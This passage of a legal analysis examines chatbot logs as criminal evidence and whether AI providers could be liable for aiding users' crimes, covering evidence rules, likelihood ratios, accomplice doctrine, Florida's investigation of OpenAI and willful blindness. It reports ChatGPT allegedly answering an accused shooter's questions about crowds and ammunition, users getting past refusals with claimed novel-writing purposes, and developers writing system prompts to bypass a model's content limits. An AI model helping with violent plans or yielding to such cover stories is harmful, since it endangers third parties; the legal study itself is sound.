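Before the first Palisades trial, the judge barred prosecutors from showing images of a burning city that they said Rinderknecht had made with ChatGPT. AP's *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused* quotes Haney calling the images "very, very prejudicial". A federal agent still described some of his requests to jurors. Later, after a passenger testified that Rinderknecht had voiced support for the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, the judge told prosecutors that his "political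 views are not part of this case", according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Rider Describes Palisades Fire Suspect’s ‘Incel Energy’* (2026). Excluding the images but allowing testimony about them reduces their emotional force without hiding the conduct, though it may not help much if the description is vivid.

A related rule, Rule 404, restricts evidence of other crimes. Malkin quotes Schaefer as telling ChatGPT that he "got away w it last year". A federal prosecutor could not use that remark to argue that Schaefer is the kind of person who smashes cars, but could offer it for another purpose, such as proving intent or identity. The judge would then have to weigh its value for that purpose against the risk that jurors would treat it as evidence of his character anyway.

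The rule of completeness, Rule 106, protects a defendant against selective quotation. If prosecutors introduce part of a conversation, he can require them to introduce any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider at the same time. Since December 2023, he can do so even if the other part would otherwise be excluded as hearsay. In the warehouse example, prosecutors who read out the question about arson investigators would probably have to include the message about the novel.

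The missing part may also show who raised a subject. A user who replies "yes, tell me more" to a chatbot's suggestion shows less initiative than one who raised the subject himself. But material added under Rule 106 must correct a misleading impression that the quoted part would leave, so a defendant cannot use the rule to introduce three years of harmless chats to show that he is a decent person.

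### Refusals and cover stories

The man in the warehouse example persisted after a refusal, and prosecutors would probably make this central to their case. They would argue that he knew from the refusal that his question looked criminal, and that instead of stopping, he chose to seek the answer by falsely claiming it was for a novel.

This is reasonable evidence that he wanted the information and knew how the request looked, but weaker evidence that he meant to burn the warehouse. Chatbots also refuse harmless requests, and many users with innocent purposes will explain themselves and try again. A novelist who was refused would naturally reply that he was writing a novel. His words might be identical to the arsonist's, so the prosecution needs evidence from outside the exchange to tell them apart.

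The most useful check is whether the novel exists. Notes or a draft from before the refusal would support the man's account, particularly if the plot involved an arson investigation. If he had mentioned the book in the first week, before the chatbot refused anything, it would also be harder to say that he made it up to get around the refusal. But even a real novel would not settle the matter, because a writer has no obvious need to know when his former partner's actual warehouse is empty.

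If there was no novel, jurors may count the lie against him. The Supreme Court accepted in *Wilson v. United States* (1896) that a jury may treat a defendant's false explanations as evidence of guilt. Those explanations were given to other people, though, and this man lied to a program. He might have lied out of embarrassment or to avoid losing his account, so prosecutors would still have to prove what he wanted to hide.

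The alleged cover story in the Palisades case was different because prosecutors said Rinderknecht meant it for investigators. His screen recordings support that argument, since a person who only wants an answer has little reason to record his screen while asking. The defense could reply that someone who has just seen a fire and struggled to reach 911 may want a record of everything he did. Jurors would have to decide which explanation better fits the rest of his behavior that night.

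Jurors in that case also heard about a less relevant kind of persistence. *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that, months before the fire, Rinderknecht repeatedly asked for pictures of a city in flames and floods, and cursed at ChatGPT when it told him the scenes were too violent. He was asking for pictures about wealth inequality, not for help with arson, and people who want to make violent art also get annoyed when software refuses. His persistence is evidence of how much he wanted the pictures. Using it to show that he wanted a real fire requires a much larger inference.

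### How much one question should count

A likelihood ratio measures how far a question to a chatbot should change someone's view of a suspect. Suppose that 60% of guilty suspects would ask a chatbot how investigators tell arson from an accident, but only 2% of innocent suspects would. The ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30, so a guilty suspect is 30 times as likely to ask as an innocent one. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

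The effect depends on the prior, which is the probability of guilt given all the other evidence. If 10 of 1,000 suspects are guilty, the prior is 1%. If six of the guilty suspects and about 20 of the 990 innocent ones ask the question, about 23% of those who ask are guilty. If half of the 1,000 suspects were guilty, 300 guilty people and 10 innocent ones would ask at the same rates, and the probability would rise to about 97%.

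The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 30, a prior of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) becomes odds of 30 to 99.

The 2% in this example is the share of innocent people who would ask the question. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to treat that figure as the chance that the suspect is innocent. With a 1% prior probability of guilt, someone who asked the question is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

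The man in the warehouse example could have either prior, depending on the other evidence. If the police have only a list of 100 people with some connection to the building, and no reason to suspect one more than another, his prior is 1%. The question then makes him worth investigating but is far from proving his guilt. If a camera shows that either he or one other person entered just before the fire, and there is no reason to suspect one more than the other, his prior is 50% and the question makes the case against him strong.

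If the police suspect the man only because the provider showed them his chats, they cannot start from a 50% probability and then add the chats as evidence, because that would count the chats twice.

The result is also very sensitive to the estimate for innocent people. The following table keeps the figure for guilty suspects at 60%.

| Innocent suspects who would ask | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a 1% prior | Probability from a 50% prior |
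|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 300 | 75% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 30 | 23% | 97% |
| 10% | 6 | 6% | 86% |
| 30% | 2 | 2% | 67% |

Many arguments about chat logs concern the first column. The juror who said that Rinderknecht was "just being human" thought that plenty of innocent people use ChatGPT as he did. A prosecutor who points out that the man asked about his former partner's warehouse, rather than warehouses in general, is trying to move the case toward the top row. Evidence that the man was writing a crime novel would move it toward the bottom.

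The absence of a question can count in a defendant's favor. On the original figures, 40% of guilty suspects and 98% of innocent ones would not ask, so finding no such question would lower a 50% prior probability of guilt to about 29%. Haney argued this way when he said that investigators had found no searches about arson. The argument is weaker if the alleged crime was impulsive, because someone who lights dry brush in a moment of anger does not need to research it.

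The ratios for the three incriminating questions in the warehouse example can be multiplied only if an innocent person who has asked one of the questions is no more likely to ask the others. A crime novelist might well ask all three. A prosecutor who multiplied three ratios of 30 would get 27,000, which would raise a 1% prior to 99.6%. Suppose instead that half of the innocent people who ask the first question go on to ask the second, and half of those ask the third, compared with 60% of the guilty at each stage. The later questions then have a ratio of only 1.2 each. The combined ratio is about 43, and the probability of guilt from a 1% prior is about 30%.

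The prosecutor in *People v. Collins* (1968), a California case about a robbery by a couple, made this error. He multiplied invented probabilities for the robbers' features, such as their car and the man's beard, and suggested the odds against another couple matching were 12 million to one. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction because he had no evidence for the figures and no proof that the features were independent. A prosecutor who offered jurors a likelihood ratio for a chatbot question would face the same objections.

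Even if the 97% in the warehouse example is calculated correctly, it is only the probability that the man set the fire, not the probability that he knew about the guard. To estimate that, a court would have to compare arsonists who know that someone is inside with arsonists who believe that the building is empty. Both groups might be equally likely to ask how investigators recognize arson. If so, the question would have a likelihood ratio of about one and would not help show whether he knew about the guard.

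## When a provider counts as helping the crime

A prompt log also contains the model's answers, so the same log that helps convict a user can be evidence that the provider helped him. Helping with another person's crime is called aiding and abetting, and in American law the helper is guilty of the crime itself. Someone who aids a murder can face the same sentence as the killer. Courts have therefore been reluctant to find that a business aided a crime merely because it knew some of its customers were criminals.

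### An act and an intent to help

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting a federal crime requires an affirmative act that furthers the crime and an intent to help bring it about. Rosemond had gone with others to sell marijuana. The buyers ran off without paying, and either he or a companion shot at them. Prosecutors argued that he was guilty of the gun offense either way. The Court ruled that if he was not the shooter, he could be convicted only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away.

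By that reasoning, a person who joins a crime knowing the whole plan intends the whole crime. But Rosemond took an active part in the drug deal, and the Court expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". A provider that knowingly keeps serving a dangerous user is more like the shop owner than like Rosemond.

The *Model Penal Code* requires the helper to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offense. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute rejected that provision. New York has a lesser offense, criminal facilitation, which is a misdemeanor in its basic form. It covers someone who provides the means or opportunity for a crime, believing he is probably helping a person who intends to commit it.

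*People v. Lauria* (California, 1967) is the best-known case of a business that knew about its customers' crimes and did not care. Lauria ran a telephone answering service, and some of his customers were prostitutes. He told the police that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, but an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charge because there was no evidence that he had tried to promote his customers' trade.

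The court said a jury could infer that a supplier intends a customer's crime if the supplier charges criminals inflated prices, sells something with no lawful use, or does far more business with criminals than lawful demand could explain. For example, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor much more morphine than his patients could need. Lauria charged everyone the same, and his service was useful to any business that received calls.

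The court in *Lauria* also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for a serious crime. Its examples included a man who sells gasoline knowing that the buyer is making Molotov cocktails for terrorism. That suggestion was not needed to decide the case, and California's highest court later held in *People v. Beeman* (1984) that an aider must intend to help the crime, not just know about it. This part of *Lauria* should still worry providers most, because the recent cases against them concern killings.

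### Technology companies and their users' wrongs

Film studios made a similar argument about knowledge in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), when they sued Sony because customers could use its Betamax video recorder to copy television programs illegally. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because people could also use the machine lawfully, such as by recording a program to watch later. Selling such a product to the general public does not make a company responsible for every illegal copy.

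In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court found that a product's lawful uses do not protect a company that encourages illegal ones. Two companies distributed file-sharing software that could carry lawful files, but they promoted it as a tool for copying music and films illegally. They advertised to users of earlier piracy services, made no effort to filter out pirated files, and earned more when people used the software more. The Court said that failing to filter would not have been enough on its own to make them liable.

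Both of those were civil copyright cases. For criminal cases, Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified-advertising website, and FedEx, the delivery company. In 2018, the Justice Department seized Backpage and charged seven people involved in running it. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from prostitution ads and then published the ads, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and limited the number of reports sent to the national center for missing children.

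Backpage's chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023, a jury convicted two more executives of conspiring to facilitate prostitution, but convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey only of money laundering. The main charges were under the Travel Act, which covers people who themselves promote or facilitate certain crimes. These charges were therefore technically not aiding charges, but they required a similar intent.

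FedEx allegedly shipped drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. Prosecutors said it continued after Congress and two federal agencies warned it, and even after some pharmacy operators were arrested. FedEx's rival UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial in 2016, and the government dropped the case four days in without explaining why. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove that FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. He had also asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The dismissal set no precedent, but it suggests that intent is hard to prove when a company treats criminals like any other customer.

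*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) applied the same idea to social media. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal terrorism law. They said the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts. The Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It rejected the claim because the companies had given the group no special treatment and had little connection to the attack. The Court left open that a business might still be liable if, for example, it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods.

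Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court considered a product that is dangerous by design. Mexico had sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most such suits unless they broke the law themselves, so Mexico had to allege that they had aided illegal sales by dealers. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling illegally. But Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale that they assisted, and they sold through distributors they did not control. To support such a general accusation, Mexico would have needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

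### Cox and the customer who says he is a pirate

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the company had received much more specific warnings. Cox provides internet service to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox's policy was to send warnings, then suspend service, then consider terminating a subscriber after 13 notices. In that period, it terminated 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

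A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Plaintiffs can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely for knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it.

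Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this too narrow. She would have kept a third route to liability based on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a person who is practically certain of a result can be treated as intending it. In her example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it could be liable for aiding the shooting, even if he hoped nobody would get hurt.

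Cox still won under her approach because it knew only which connection someone had used, and the person responsible might have been any member of a household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for piracy.

The disagreement matters less in criminal cases because the majority was interpreting copyright law. A criminal court would start from *Rosemond*, which does not limit prosecutors to the majority's two routes to liability. Sotomayor's opinion is useful to a criminal court because it draws on the general law of aiding. But it was a minority view in a civil case, and she took her test for intent from the law of civil wrongs.

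### How far a chatbot resembles an internet connection

Providers will probably compare themselves to Cox. The comparison holds on one important point, because a general-purpose chatbot has plenty of lawful uses and nobody could plausibly say that OpenAI tailored ChatGPT to crime. Providers also forbid criminal use and train their models to refuse some requests. The Court counted Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had discouraged infringement, and a provider could likewise cite its refusals and bans as evidence that it discourages crime.

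The comparison is weaker here because Cox carried data without composing any of it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each request. If a user describes a planned robbery and the model improves the plan, the answer looks like the affirmative act that *Rosemond* requires. A person who wrote the same answer would run a serious risk of accomplice liability.

But the act does not show that the provider intended to help the crime. Usually nobody at the company knows about the request when the model answers it. The people who trained and released the model made their decisions earlier, about users in general. Their knowledge resembles that of the gun manufacturers, who were sure that some dealers would break the law but could not say which. Gervais and Nay's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes could supply the missing intent, but no American criminal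 court has adopted it.

A provider can also find out more than Cox could. Cox could not see what its subscribers were doing or which member of a household was doing it, whereas a provider can open the conversation and usually knows whose account it is. This access removes Sotomayor's reason for ruling in Cox's favor, but only for conversations that someone has read. For unread conversations, prosecutors would need another way to show knowledge, such as willful blindness.

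Chatbot providers also have more control than internet companies. The Court noted that internet companies cannot directly control how people use their connections, whereas a chatbot's provider can block an answer before the user sees it. Plaintiffs will argue that a company with this much control is responsible for what gets through. But under *Grokster*, at least in copyright law, failing to prevent wrongdoing does not by itself prove that a company wanted to assist it. The failure may still be negligent, which would be a separate claim.

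Just Security draws three factors from Backpage and FedEx that could help a court infer intent. One is how detailed the help was. Backpage's staff rewrote individual ads, while FedEx only delivered parcels. On this factor alone, chatbots look more like Backpage because they give detailed, personal answers. But detail was good evidence against Backpage because its employees had to read an ad to rewrite it, and so understood what they were helping to sell. A chatbot's detailed answer is not evidence that any employee understood what the chatbot was helping with.

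Another factor in the guide is whether the help went mainly to criminals or to ordinary customers as well. A chatbot that explains how a pistol works gives much the same explanation to a hunter, a novelist and a murderer. This factor therefore favors providers, though it would favor them less if the answer, like Backpage's advice on evading its own moderators, were useful only to a criminal.

The remaining factor is business strategy. Backpage pursued the prostitution market when its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. A company would be in a similar position if it sold an unrestricted chatbot on hacking forums, as the sellers of WormGPT did in 2023. Internal messages showing that managers had removed a safeguard to keep criminals as customers would also be damaging. The outcome is harder to predict if a company weakened a safeguard because it annoyed ordinary users, knowing that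 some criminals would benefit. That may be reckless, but under *Rosemond* it is probably not aiding.

Federal prosecutors seem unlikely to test these limits soon. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was speaking about cryptocurrency, but added that the law is "technology neutral". His remarks describe how the department intends to use its discretion. A later administration could change that policy, and it does not bind state prosecutors.

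### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. The shooting killed two people and wounded six others (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Phoenix Ikner, a student, is charged with the murders. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

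Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Uthmeier, Ikner asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. The state's fullest public account of the logs is in its later civil complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). The complaint takes most of its quotations from *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal suit that Vandana Joshi filed in May 2026 after the shooting killed her husband, Tiru Chabba.

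According to the state's complaint, Ikner talked to ChatGPT about Hitler, the Oklahoma City bombing and attempts to assassinate the president. He asked how many victims it would take for a school shooting to get national attention. ChatGPT answered that even a shooting with fewer victims could, for example at an elementary school or major college. He also asked whether he could load one kind of ammunition into a different kind of gun. ChatGPT warned that this could damage the gun or injure the shooter, then told him about a "niche" product for converting the ammunition. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university.

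Some details need checking against the full logs. According to the complaint, ChatGPT explained how to operate a Glock handgun minutes before the attack, while WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) describes instructions for taking the safety off a shotgun three minutes before. The complaint also quotes ChatGPT as telling Ikner that the student union was busy on Friday evenings, but the attack took place just before lunchtime on a Thursday. That sentence alone would not have led him there at that hour, so the rest of ChatGPT's answer needs checking too.

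The complaint makes the broader claim that ChatGPT advised Hisham Abugharbieh, the man accused of murdering two University of South Florida students, on how to dispose of bodies. According to the affidavit in his own case, ChatGPT responded to the question about a garbage bag and a dumpster by saying that it sounded dangerous. A complaint is one side's argument, and its summary of a conversation can be less favorable to the party being sued than the conversation itself was.

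Uthmeier's theory relies on Florida's law of principals, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). But Florida's standard jury instruction requires a principal to have a conscious intent that the crime take place. If a person had given these answers, prosecutors would have to show that he understood what Ikner was planning and wanted to help, but since ChatGPT gave them, prosecutors need to prove the intent of people at OpenAI.

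Federal courts can convict a company for crimes that its employees commit as part of their jobs and partly for its benefit, under *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), which Just Security cites. Florida would therefore probably have to find an employee who knew about Ikner's plan and chose to assist it, or a management decision meant to help people like him.

The state's subpoena seems better suited to finding a bad policy than a guilty employee. It demands OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, its organizational charts, and a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT. The published list of demands does not mention flags or reviewers' notes on Ikner's account, though these would show whether anyone had read his messages before the shooting. OpenAI says it identified an account believed to be his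 after learning of the attack, and then gave the information to the police (WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). If nobody had read the chats before then, the case for aiding is very weak. The aiding claim over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, differs because it relies on what OpenAI's staff allegedly knew beforehand.

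OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told Schneider that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that the questions need not have caused alarm, since a student afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen if one occurred at his university. It also argues that withholding the answers probably would not have prevented the attack.

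Some of these replies answer a charge of aiding better than others. A man who looks up a victim's address for a killer, knowing why he wants it, can be an accomplice even if the address is in the phone book. Prosecutors generally don't have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help, so Reason's doubt about prevention is more relevant to a civil negligence claim. The point about alarm is stronger because it concerns what a reader would have understood. It works well for each question alone, but less well for a conversation that moves from the number of victims to the busiest hours and then to the gun.

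Prosecutors who cannot prove that a company intended to help could charge it with its own offense, based on recklessness or criminal negligence. Just Security gives examples in which companies avoided conviction. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, although prosecutors argued that executives knew about the defect and put cost first. In Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company whose self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

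Florida has gone further in civil court, where Uthmeier sued OpenAI's companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. In the complaint, he accuses ChatGPT of having "aided and abetted" multiple murders, but he does not need to prove that OpenAI meant to help a killer. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The trade-practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation and defines "willful" to include what a company should have known. This standard is much easier to prove than the intent required for aiding.

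A federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Uthmeier then asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). In Joshi's separate suit, OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, and Joshi has replied that it does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

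No criminal charges against OpenAI had emerged by late September 2026. The investigation was still under way on September 8, when Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Three weeks later, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described charges as possible. A statute that required only knowledge, as New York's facilitation offense roughly does, would remove the largest obstacle to Uthmeier's case, though he does not concede that existing law is inadequate by asking for a new one.

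### A prosecution based on system prompts

Chinese prosecutors had stronger evidence of intent in a case about a different kind of harm. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The app ran on an existing language model, and the court found that the developers had written its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to get around the model's limits on sexual content.

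The defendants appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. They said they had wanted to make the companions more lifelike, not to produce pornography. The case does not fit the American law of aiding, because the court treated the developers as producers of the material and did not require any user to have committed a crime. Florida's theory, by contrast, depends on a crime that someone else committed with a gun.

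System prompts could still be valuable evidence in an American case. People write them, they apply to every conversation, and they record what the company wanted the model to do. An instruction to help users avoid the police would resemble Backpage's coaching of its advertisers. An instruction to discuss weapons frankly would prove much less, since a company might write it for hunters or novelists. Alien Chat's developers were in a worse position because the output they had allegedly asked for was itself illegal.

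### Whether the warehouse provider helped

In the warehouse example, the model gave the man an explanation of how investigators distinguish arson from an accident. The explanation may have helped him if he used it to disguise the fire. But nobody at the provider had read the chats when the model generated it, and a novelist would have received the same answer. The provider closed the account when a reviewer read the chats. A charge of aiding arson against the provider would almost certainly fail on these facts.

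The provider's decision not to tell the police does not change this, because aiding requires an affirmative act and silence rarely counts as one. A prosecutor would need evidence that the provider stayed silent as part of an agreement to help the man, and nothing in the example suggests such an agreement.

The second account is harder. If the provider did not recognize him, it knew no more about him than about any other new customer. But if the reviewer recognized him and let him stay, he would resemble Sotomayor's customer who announces that his last provider cut him off for piracy. The provider would know who he was and what he had been asking, and its model would keep answering him.

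Even so, the reviewer would not be practically certain of a fire. The question about arson investigators would be weak evidence on its own even after a fire, and the reviewer would have to predict the fire beforehand. The other questions and the user's return after a ban would make him more suspicious, but probably not to the level of Sotomayor's gun example.

The provider would be at serious risk of conviction if the man wrote that he would burn the warehouse on Friday, and an employee who believed him kept the account open because the man paid for an expensive subscription. *Lauria*'s remark about the gasoline seller and Sotomayor's view of near-certain knowledge would then both support a conviction. A court that required purpose might still acquit, since the employee wanted only the subscription fee. In New York, prosecutors could avoid that argument by charging criminal facilitation.

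## When refusing to look counts as knowing

Employees of an AI provider do not read most of what its users type. If a user plans a crime in a conversation that no employee opened, the company can truthfully say it did not know about the plan. A prosecutor may reply that the company chose not to know. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

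### The two requirements

The leading definition comes from a civil dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French manufacturer, had an American patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer would infringe any American patent, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryer to one of SEB's American competitors.

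SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing patent infringement, which requires knowledge that the induced conduct infringes a patent. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent when it made its first sales. The Supreme Court still ruled for SEB in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), which is named after Pentalpha's parent company. It held that a defendant is willfully blind only if he himself believes a fact to be highly probable and takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

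The Court found enough evidence of both. Pentalpha's president held many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. The Court could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to create "plausible deniability".

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought this test too loose, because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

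### Drivers who did not look in the trunk

Criminal courts had used the doctrine for decades, often against people carrying drugs. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man agreed to drive a stranger's car from Mexico to the United States for $100. Officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment in the trunk. He said he knew about the compartment but not what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing in the drugs.

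Suppose another driver thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a stranger's car contains drugs, and drives it across the border anyway. He is reckless, because he knows about a serious risk, but he is not willfully blind, because he does not think the drugs are probably there. A driver who never wonders why a stranger would pay him for such an easy job may be negligent.

Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented in *Jewell*. He objected that the trial judge had not told jurors that the driver had to be aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, or that they had to acquit him if he actually believed it did not. Both requirements come from section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

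The code's rule is broader than *Global-Tech* in one respect, because it does not require any effort to avoid the truth. A driver who is nearly sure he is carrying drugs and drives on has knowledge under the code. But the rule covers only existing facts. For a future result, the code requires practical certainty. A provider's employee could therefore know, under the code, that a user is planning a robbery without knowing that the user will carry it out.

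In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the same appeals court considered whether the reason for staying ignorant matters. Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car through Arizona with about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She admitted suspecting there were drugs in the car, but said she began to suspect only after passing the last exit before a checkpoint. The court upheld her conviction and held that prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense if caught. However, it suggested that a choice to stay ignorant might not be deliberate if it was made under coercion or without any real alternative.

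Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, repeated his objection. He wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute to people just because they seem as blameworthy as those it covers. He also doubted that willfully blind people are always as blameworthy as those who know. A lawyer who avoids learning whether his client is lying may be less guilty than one who knowingly presents false testimony, depending on why he avoided it.

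He also complained that the Court seemed to approve the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without hearing from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) likewise notes that the ruling could apply to all such crimes, and that the Court had never before let willful blindness replace actual knowledge. Nearly every federal appeals court had already adopted the doctrine, so the ruling changed less in practice than that suggests.

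The doctrine can also apply to a chatbot's user. Suppose the man in the warehouse example thinks a guard probably sleeps in the building. When the chatbot starts to explain how warehouses arrange night security, he tells it to skip that part. His message would be good evidence that he was avoiding the answer, and a jury could treat him as knowing someone was inside. Prosecutors would still need other evidence that he was practically certain the guard would die.

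### Knowing that some users offend

A provider with millions of users can be sure that some of them are planning crimes. Courts have considered similar knowledge in lawsuits against online marketplaces and video sites, and have usually found it insufficient.

In *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay, Inc.* (2010), the jeweler sued eBay over counterfeit Tiffany jewelry sold on its site. Tiffany had bought samples in 2004 and 2005 and found that about three-quarters were fake. The trial court thought these surveys were flawed, but it accepted that a significant portion of the jewelry was counterfeit and that eBay knew it had a general problem with counterfeits.

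The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for eBay on this claim. It held that eBay could be liable only if it had "some contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing or will infringe". On Tiffany's figures, a buyer who picked a listing at random would probably have received a fake, but Tiffany's surveys did not identify the sellers, so they did not give eBay the knowledge required for liability. When Tiffany reported a particular listing, eBay removed it, usually within 12 hours.

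The court added that eBay could not protect itself by "looking the other way". If eBay had suspected counterfeiting and intentionally avoided finding out about the listings or the sellers, a court might have treated it as knowing about them. But eBay was spending as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety, and its "fraud engine" software searched for suspicious listings using about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany.

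The same court applied this distinction to YouTube in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012). Media companies had sued over about 79,000 video clips. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of all streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates alone could not prove that YouTube knew of any particular infringement.

Internal documents about particular content put YouTube at greater legal risk. In 2005, one founder wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, and another asked to leave them up because "another week or two can't hurt". In a 2006 report, the third founder listed television shows available on the site and called such content "blatantly illegal". The appeals court said jurors could infer from this evidence that YouTube knew of specific infringements, and sent the case back. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in *Viacom International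 Inc. v. YouTube* (2013), finding neither specific knowledge nor willful blindness. The parties settled in 2014, according to Mass Law Blog's *Second Circuit Revisits DMCA “Red Flag” Safe Harbor* (2025).

These cases give chatbot providers only limited help. The copyright statute in *Viacom* expressly says that a website need not monitor its users to keep its legal protection, which is why the court refused to turn willful blindness into a general duty to search. No such provision governs a chatbot user's plan to kill someone, so a court could give more weight to a company's general suspicions.

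A later trademark case also shows that a defendant can be willfully blind without knowing any offender's name. K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters* describes *Omega v. 375 Canal* (2021) as reaffirming the standard in *Tiffany*. The defendant, the landlord of a property on Canal Street in New York, argued that Omega, the watchmaker, had not identified a specific vendor to whom the landlord had knowingly continued to lease space. The Second Circuit held that Omega did not need to identify one, because the landlord had been willfully blind to who the counterfeiters were. A chatbot provider that suspected a group of accounts and avoided identifying the people behind them could face the same argument.

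### Whose knowledge is the company's

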